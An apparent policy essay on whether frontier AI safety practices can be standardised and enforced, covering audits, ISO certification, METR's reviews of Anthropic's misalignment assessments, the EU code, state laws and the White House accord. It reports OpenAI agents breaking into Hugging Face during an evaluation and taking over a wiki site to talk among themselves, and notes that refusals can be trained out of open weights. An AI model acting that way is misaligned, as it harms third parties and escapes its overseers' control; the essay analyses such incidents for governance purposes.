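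The network plans to deal with agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). That may take a while. In an earlier summary of the network's discussions, UK AISI wrote that members agreed evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but that the science of how to do so was not yet settled.

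Secrecy also makes evaluations harder for outsiders to repeat. Canada's institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should publish enough for readers to understand and trust a result. It makes an exception, as UK AISI explains, for details such as biological test questions and methods of getting past safeguards. The public may therefore learn how an evaluator tested the most dangerous capabilities but won't be able to rerun the test.

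### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 avoid most of these difficulties because they don't depend on testing a model. The standard, published in December 2023, describes a management system for organising a company's work on AI risk. The company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An auditor can check much of this by reading records and interviewing staff.

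Private certification bodies do the audits, not ISO or IEC. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 from 2025, sets requirements for those bodies, and a national accreditation service can check them. Britain's service accredited the first certification body under its scheme, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to the think tank CEPA. Google's and Microsoft's certificates cover only parts of their AI operations, so a customer needs to check the scope. CEPA also notes that a certificate does not guarantee that Anthropic's Claude is safe from misuse. The standard sets no threshold for biological or cyber risk. In principle, a company could find that its model was dangerous, have the right manager accept the risk, record the decision properly and keep its certificate.

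In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC published the first European standard designed to help companies comply with the AI Act. It similarly concerns how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls.

A lapse that Anthropic disclosed shows what outside tests and management audits can each miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters supposed to stop the company's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. An outsider who tested the public product could have found the filters working perfectly. A management audit might have found the gap, but only if the auditor had asked to see which traffic the filters covered. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself in its August report, and management systems are meant to find such problems,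 but eleven months is a long time for one to go unnoticed.

Evidence about process still has value. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI researchers for arguing that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers show that they made careful decisions throughout a plane's design, not only that it didn't crash in testing. But the paper also warns of "paper safety", in which the documents become a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the company already planned to do.

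### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of both the models and the company. Auditors would examine security, how managers make safety decisions, and models that a company uses only internally. METR had begun to study such models by March 2026, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

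The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this level the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, take less of it on trust and assess the company as a whole. The third level goes further, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

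Nobody can yet audit a developer at the third or fourth level, for technical and organisational reasons. An auditor who reports today that a developer complies with a standard is therefore relying partly on the developer's honesty.

Audits also go out of date. An ISO management certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Brundage and colleagues think some conclusions about an AI system could become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or incident, and monitor the rest automatically.

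Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, or for a company that arranges insurance for AI. These organisations would gain work or influence if the industry adopted the plan. Their staff also know better than most people how much outside evaluators currently get to see.

### What METR could and could not confirm

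Anthropic argued in its August report that, as of 15 July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. In February, it had called the same risk very low. The August report argued, among other things, that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment would probably have come to light, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

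Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes after hearing the company's comments.

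The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

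A member of the public who read only Anthropic's report would therefore have thought its monitoring was better than it was. Jurkovic and colleagues could correct that impression because they saw more. But they had only the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the evidence it described, and had little means of checking whether that description was accurate or complete.

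Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper investigation of another part of the same report, on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

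Under an AI safety standard, an auditor would have to answer questions such as whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR had far better access than any member of the public, and the best answer it could give was "plausible". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. A standard would have to specify who decides in such a case, and whether the developer must act as though its model has crossed the threshold.

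Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had left out. Readers of the November assessment therefore had to take more on trust than readers of the October review, although METR had seen far more.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks talk of verification is premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival developers could then learn from one another's methods, independent scientists could join the debate about standards, and everyone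 could see which evaluators do good work.

A standards body could make some claims precise enough to check. For example, it could require a developer to state that its model scored below 30% on a named test with certain tools and 50 attempts per task. But if nobody knows how the score relates to real harm, an auditor could confirm the claim without learning whether the model was safe. Cotra's order of evidence first and standard later therefore seems right for loss of control. It is less obviously right for protecting model weights or reporting incidents, where an auditor can inspect an access log or compare the company's internal incident records with its reports.

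### Who the auditor depends on

The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm to review safety controls that it helped design.

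Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may do this work would probably bring the company business. But anyone can check the gap she identifies, because it is in the text of the accord. She also concedes that firms like hers lack some of the necessary skills. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, and traditional auditors know how to examine a company's controls, but neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

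METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

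Some critics find this far from sufficient. The blogger SE Gyges accepts that METR is professional and candid but denies that it is independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

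METR's record is a partial answer. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and the October review was also unfavourable. METR's social ties to Anthropic evidently don't prevent it from criticising the company in public. The objection about access is harder to answer, since no law obliges Anthropic to let METR back in after a finding that stops a product launch.

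The best evidence on whether an auditor's dependence on its client matters comes from pollution control. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

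The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Measurements are also much easier to repeat on a smokestack than on a frontier model. Still, the result supports Brundage and colleagues' call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want rules to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between jobs at auditors and developers. They propose a new non-profit body that would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the American board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

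### Were certified companies safer?

The payment-card industry has required security assessments for about two decades, and its record is discouraging. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its systems. Heartland, a payment processor, also passed an assessment in 2008, the year thieves took data on more than 100 million cards.

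In 2009 a senior Visa executive defended the standard by saying that no company had yet been found to comply with it at the time of a breach. That may well have been true, since a company can pass its assessment in the spring and switch off a protection by the autumn. But investigators examine a company much more closely after a breach and usually find some lapse, and many companies that thieves have left alone may have similar lapses. Visa's defence therefore doesn't show that compliance prevented breaches, and it suggests that a yearly certificate is weak evidence of a company's security on any given day.

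A certificate that is easy to get can even attract less trustworthy companies. In 2011 the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that did not, and found that those with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe checked applicants lightly, and dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable. Sites certified under a rival scheme with somewhat stricter requirements were more trustworthy.

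More thorough examination helps, but it can still miss flaws. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, licensed laboratories can examine a product's design as well as the product itself. Chips from the German manufacturer Infineon passed at one of the higher levels. In 2017 researchers discovered that the chips generated weak encryption keys, a flaw that affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. They found it by studying keys the chips had produced, without the certifying laboratory's access.

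These failures don't prove that certification made anyone less safe. Target might have been breached sooner without the card rules, and there is no comparable group of large retailers that ignored them. The TRUSTe study compares certified sites with others, but it concerns small promises about privacy. In all these cases, customers learned little from the certificate alone about which companies or products were secure. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness among frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are all certified, so certification doesn't show which of the four is most careful.

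## What would make competing developers comply?

An audit changes what a developer does only if the developer loses something by failing it. Browser makers could pressure websites to upgrade TLS because nearly everybody reached websites through their browsers, each browser could see which version a server chose, and a site that refused to upgrade lost visitors. Nobody has that much power over frontier AI developers, though regulators, large customers, insurers and courts each have some.

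### How large a penalty it would take

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard is worth 2 units to the company that adopts it, because some customers prefer a safer product, and costs 4 units to run. If no rival adopts it, the company also loses 6 units of business to competitors whose models come out sooner or refuse fewer requests. This 6-unit loss shrinks as more rivals adopt the safeguard and reaches zero when they all do.

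| Share of rivals that comply | Benefit | Running cost | Business lost | Net result | Penalty needed for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 6 | −8 | Just over 8 |
| One-third | 2 | 4 | 4 | −6 | Just over 6 |
| Two-thirds | 2 | 4 | 2 | −4 | Just over 4 |
| All | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 | Just over 2 |

A developer acting alone will skip the safeguard unless skipping costs it more than 8. If all the developers move on the same day, a penalty of just over 2 is enough. A common date therefore does most of the work, but it can't do all of it, because each developer would still be 2 units better off without the safeguard. The network upgrade in the earlier example eventually paid for itself, and this safeguard never does. (The table leaves out any business a company might win by being the only one to skip, which would raise the last figure.)

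A penalty has to be larger if violations are not always caught. A regulator that catches one violation in four needs a fine of just over 8 to have the same effect as a certain loss of 2. A common date is also less effective if one company ignores it. If one of a developer's three equal rivals refuses to take part, the two-thirds row applies, and the penalty needed to make the developer comply is just over 4.

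### The EU's code and the fines behind it

The European Union comes closest to having a browser maker's power, because it can shut developers out of a large market. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, then have independent experts evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. It can then order a developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that an evaluation can take place before release.

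The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Refusing to hand over information or give access to a model has a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million. A developer whose documents would reveal a serious breach might therefore be tempted to withhold them, though the Commission could still pursue the breach by other means.

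The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. The European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which means less paperwork and fewer surprises for them. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

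The code therefore serves much the same purpose as a European standard, though no standards body wrote it. Under the AI Act, developers may rely on a code only until a European standard covers the same duties. Following that standard would give them a presumption of conformity. A standard from CEN and CENELEC could eventually replace the code, but they are already late with their standards for high-risk uses, so this may take years.

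Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in 2025 and is still not on the list. The prospect of extra questions has evidently not persuaded it to sign.

The AI Office first used its new powers to send information requests to more than 30 model providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI companies as the first real test of the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

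Unlike a browser maker, the Commission often depends on others to report what has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on other firms' models.

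The European Commission's AI Office also has few people to follow up on the information it receives. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

But the threat of a fine can influence companies before regulators impose one. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months. No case led to a fine in the first year, yet Christoph thinks platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it seriously.

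The Commission's power to withdraw a model is harder to use. Browser makers blocked old TLS versions when well under 1% of connections still used them, so few people noticed. Withdrawing a leading AI model could disrupt thousands of European businesses, and the developer would know the Commission was reluctant to do it. The threat of withdrawal is more believable for a model that nobody depends on yet, which is a good reason to evaluate models before release.

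### State laws that refer to standards

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

This clause gives standards bodies a limited role in American law, but it only requires developers to describe how they approach standards. A developer could comply by explaining why it prefers its own methods to a finished INCITS standard. If its framework says that it follows the standard, however, that commitment becomes enforceable, because the developer must comply with its own framework. It can still drop the commitment by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

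The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" also covers companies' private agreements alongside formal standards. A developer could cite a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, or tests from the Standards Authority that three developers are planning, even though neither organisation has to follow ANSI's rules on balance and objections.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and much less for the leading developers. A fine of that size would rarely outweigh the advantage of releasing a model early, unless the developer committed many violations.

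But the law's main purpose is disclosure, not fines. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that government can check and future laws can use. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If this works, it will make other penalties more likely, because regulators, customers and courts will know more about what went wrong.

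New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the three states broadly share requirements for a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and some form of independent accountability. Illinois goes furthest on accountability by requiring independent verification of key disclosures. Verifiers will need to agree on what to check, and a standards body could specify it.

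Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that matching state laws could add up to a national standard without Congress. OpenAI would benefit, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several, and a company already bound by California law has reason to want its rivals bound too. He also warns states against adding other requirements or conducting highly technical reviews, which he thinks federal experts should do. Some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws altogether, so companies cannot be sure how long those laws will last.

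### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four commitments. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should also check them, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

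The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Due by | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for its technical controls |
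| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

These dates resemble the browser makers' joint announcement of 2018. In the invented example, such a date would reduce the penalty needed from just over 8 to just over 2, at least if nobody important stayed out. But the accord has no formal penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

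A company that breaks a public promise might still face consequences, because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims and the Federal Trade Commission could argue that the broken promise is one. Trump did not include the commission when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but he did say he would appoint about ten people to oversee the whole effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

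The companies have also not agreed on what the controls should be. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as promising "minimum internal standards", which could mean a different set for each of the six companies. All six could then meet the January deadline while testing for different dangers. They promised in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so a common standard may follow. Unless they take it to a body like INCITS, people outside those meetings will have no right to have their objections answered.

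The accord also mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress did so, the companies' own practices would be the obvious starting point. That gives the companies a reason to follow the accord now, but also to keep its demands modest.

### Customers and hosts

A government can refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't meet a standard, without passing a law that binds the whole industry. OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules includes such a condition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal reads as a list of duties when it is a sequence, because the purchasing condition, the audits and the comparable reports all depend on earlier steps. A purchasing officer can't demand a passing result before somebody has defined the test. A standards body could usefully define that test even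 if it had no power of its own.

The US government has so far relied on a voluntary and partly secret arrangement. An executive order from June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA sets the classified threshold and decides which models cross it, and that the government has published no criteria for choosing the partners. A customer therefore can't work out how to qualify as a partner, and outside experts can't catch errors in the threshold. NIST's advisers criticised a similar reliance on the NSA after the random-number generator affair.

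Britain could use purchasing more openly. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for auditors of AI systems used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify auditors that meet them, which might also help them win private contracts. This would create demand for good auditors, but it would influence a frontier developer only as far as the developer wanted to supply critical infrastructure.

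Cloud companies look more like browser makers, because developers need computing power to offer a model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest clouds, could refuse to host a model without a recognised certificate. But enforcing that rule would go against their own interests, because Google competes with the other developers, Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. A developer that owns its data centres could also ignore the rule.

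Apple and Google could impose a similar condition in their app stores. This would cost them less, since neither store depends on one chatbot, and would quickly reach consumers. But it would miss the many businesses that connect to models directly and anyone who opens a chatbot in a browser. Cloud companies and app stores also can't see whether a developer ran a proper test, so they would have to trust a certificate, and current certificates reveal little about how dangerous a model is.

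### Insurers and courts

Insurers have enforced safety standards before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password. In both cases, insurers had paid many claims and could see which precautions reduced them. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by frontier AI, and some American insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary business policies instead of pricing the risk.

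Someone who suffers harm can argue in court that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard makes the argument easier because it shows what reasonable care might involve. A company can't always defend itself by pointing out that its rivals were just as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. The court held the owner liable even though few tugs carried reliable radios at the time. A court could apply similar reasoning to a developer that ignored an AI standard, even if most of the industry had ignored it too.

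Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has already helped bring a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of violating California's computer fraud law and cite SB 53 to argue that a model's autonomy is no defence. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

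Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer worth 200 units has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units a year, but the developer can lose at most 200, so its expected loss is only 0.2 units, or 2% of the expected harm. Even a perfectly informed court could therefore make the developer account for only a small part of the danger. A law could require developers to carry insurance for much more than they are worth, provided insurers were willing to sell it.

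### The companies each arrangement misses

The EU code and the White House accord cover different companies.

| Company | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta, Nvidia | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere | Signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed |

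Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have accepted safety commitments under both. That is encouraging for practices that both cover, such as monitoring a model for dangerous abilities. But most other American companies have signed only one, so a developer deciding whether to delay a model can usually find a rival that has not made the same promise.

Safety practices are harder to enforce on open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can often remove its refusals with a little extra training. The AI Act exempts many open models from some of its duties, but not models it classes as posing systemic risk. The Commission could fine the developer and tell European websites to stop offering the model, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded, so any gatekeeper has to act before release. A careful developer might also lose more business if customers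 can switch to a free model, though perhaps not much more if they need the most capable model available.

Many leading open models come from China, which has its own standards system. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued requirements for generative AI services in 2024. They call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. Companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and assessors draw on the TC260 requirements.

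So China already combines a technical standard for AI with a gatekeeper, and Chinese companies can't easily ignore the standard. But the tests mostly concern banned political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass them and still help someone make a biological weapon. They also apply to services inside China, not to weights that a foreigner downloads. TC260's broader framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance.

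Chinese developers have at least joined discussions about common practice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent among its contributors, alongside the British Standards Institution. The report doesn't bind its contributors, but it calls for safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence and for ways to verify that companies keep their commitments. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had stable arrangements for reporting incidents or for governing open models.

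The diplomatic divide between the United States and China may make a joint standard less likely. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the two governments' approaches have moved apart. According to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), 29 countries agreed in July 2026 to create an AI cooperation organisation headquartered in China, without the United States. In September, however, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. To use it well, they would need a common format for describing incidents. SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, could write that format without a new treaty because both countries already vote in it.

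### Are promises enough?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. The accord had dates about two months after it was signed, while Congress has not agreed on a law. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier congressional report on AI already "rendered obsolete" by the technology. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies need latitude to innovate in safety as well as in capability.

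Voluntary cooperation has also produced results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, although no law requires developers to let it test their models.

Such cooperation can easily fail, as it did at the same institute. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute lost its early access for 17 days. The companies may have been willing to keep helping. A British legal duty would have given them a reason to resist the American pressure, though it would not have removed that pressure.

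Critics doubt that the companies' good intentions will survive competition. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. A later New York Times report gives this view some support. According to Duball's summary of the report, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company did not act on them.

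Much of this disagreement depends on how expensive the promised safeguards are. Suppose the safeguard in the first example cost 1 unit instead of 4, and a lone adopter lost 3 units of business instead of 6. A developer acting alone would still lose 2 overall, but if everyone adopted the safeguard, each would gain 1 and none would want to stop. A common adoption date would then be enough, without any penalty. Several of the accord's steps may be like this, since Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of them.

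Holding back a finished model for months is much more expensive. The companies could meet every deadline in December and January without showing that they would hold back a model. The best evidence that one might is OpenAI's decision, the day before the accord, to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. No American law required it to stop, but the company was under intense scrutiny after the break-in, so the decision doesn't show what it would do once public attention moved on.

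## Which AI safety practices are ready to be standardised

Filling in an accident report is far less of a burden for a developer than holding back a finished model, so a standard for accident reports need not wait for a standard on holding back models. The history of internet standards suggests four tests of whether a practice is ready: whether experts agree on the method, as most cryptographers came to agree on ML-KEM; whether outsiders can check who follows it, as anyone can with TLS versions; whether a company gains by adopting it alone, as users of SSH did; and whether someone can penalise refusal, as browser makers did with SHA-1.

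| Practice | Experts agree on the method | Outsiders can check | A lone adopter gains | Someone can penalise refusal | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | On the contents, less on what counts | Partly | Little | Yes, in some places | Yes, for the format |
| Protection of model weights | Mostly | Yes, with access | Yes | Partly | Yes, except against the strongest attackers |
| Disclosure of evaluation methods | Mostly, for automated tests | Yes | Somewhat | Partly | Yes |
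| Jailbreak severity ratings | Not yet | Often | Somewhat | No | For trial use |
| Containment during training and testing | Increasingly | Yes, with access | Yes | Partly | Nearly |
| Monitoring of models | On the need, not the technique | Only its coverage | Somewhat | Partly | Only in part |
| Capability thresholds | No | Partly | No | Only for breaking the company's own | No |
| Rules for pausing | No | Releases yes, training hardly | No | Rarely | No, except after an accident |

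The first test matters most. A practice that experts don't yet understand isn't ready even if a regulator could impose it, because a penalty can enforce a bad method as easily as a good one. A practice that fails only the last test may still be worth standardising, because a gatekeeper may emerge later. Browser makers, for example, agreed to require TLS 1.2 when it was ten years old.

### Incident reports

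On 21 September 2026, two days before its chief executive was due to brief the UN Security Council, OpenAI published a proposal for international standards, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It wants the United States to lead the work through CAISI, together with other countries' AI institutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects that the standards could cover:

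- how much of a company's AI research runs without people
- which automated research should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

The standards would not be licences or conditions for release, and each government would decide whether to write them into law.

Measuring automated research is probably the least ready of these practices. Even with Anthropic's confidential evidence, METR could reach only a tentative view. Incident reports are much simpler to standardise. Few people would dispute that a report should identify the model and describe what it had access to, what it did, who was affected and how the company found out.

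The hard part is deciding which incidents count. According to Curi (2026), OpenAI wants the standards to cover incidents in test settings as well as in the real world. That is sensible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

OpenAI's record shows why a company shouldn't decide alone when to disclose an incident. Its agents took over part of a German wiki-style site and used it to communicate with one another. The public learned of this from outside researchers and Reuters, whose anonymous sources said OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns*.

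A few days later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposed a legal duty to notify victims when a model gets round another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. That clearly covers the Hugging Face incident. But if the wiki let anyone edit its pages, the agents may not have got round any control, and the rule would not have covered that incident, which had just embarrassed OpenAI. Lehane also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still deciding which ones.

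A developer gains little from reporting incidents if its rivals don't, because it will look more accident-prone than they do. Aviation, which OpenAI cites as a model for shared technical standards, has partly solved this problem. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and their regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar rule might make AI developers more willing to report near misses. California and the EU can already penalise developers for not reporting serious incidents, so a standards body would mainly need to supply a common form and a severity scale. An auditor could then compare a company's reports with its internal records, although incidents the company never recorded would be hard to find.

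### Protecting the weights

The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
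| 2 | A skilled hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

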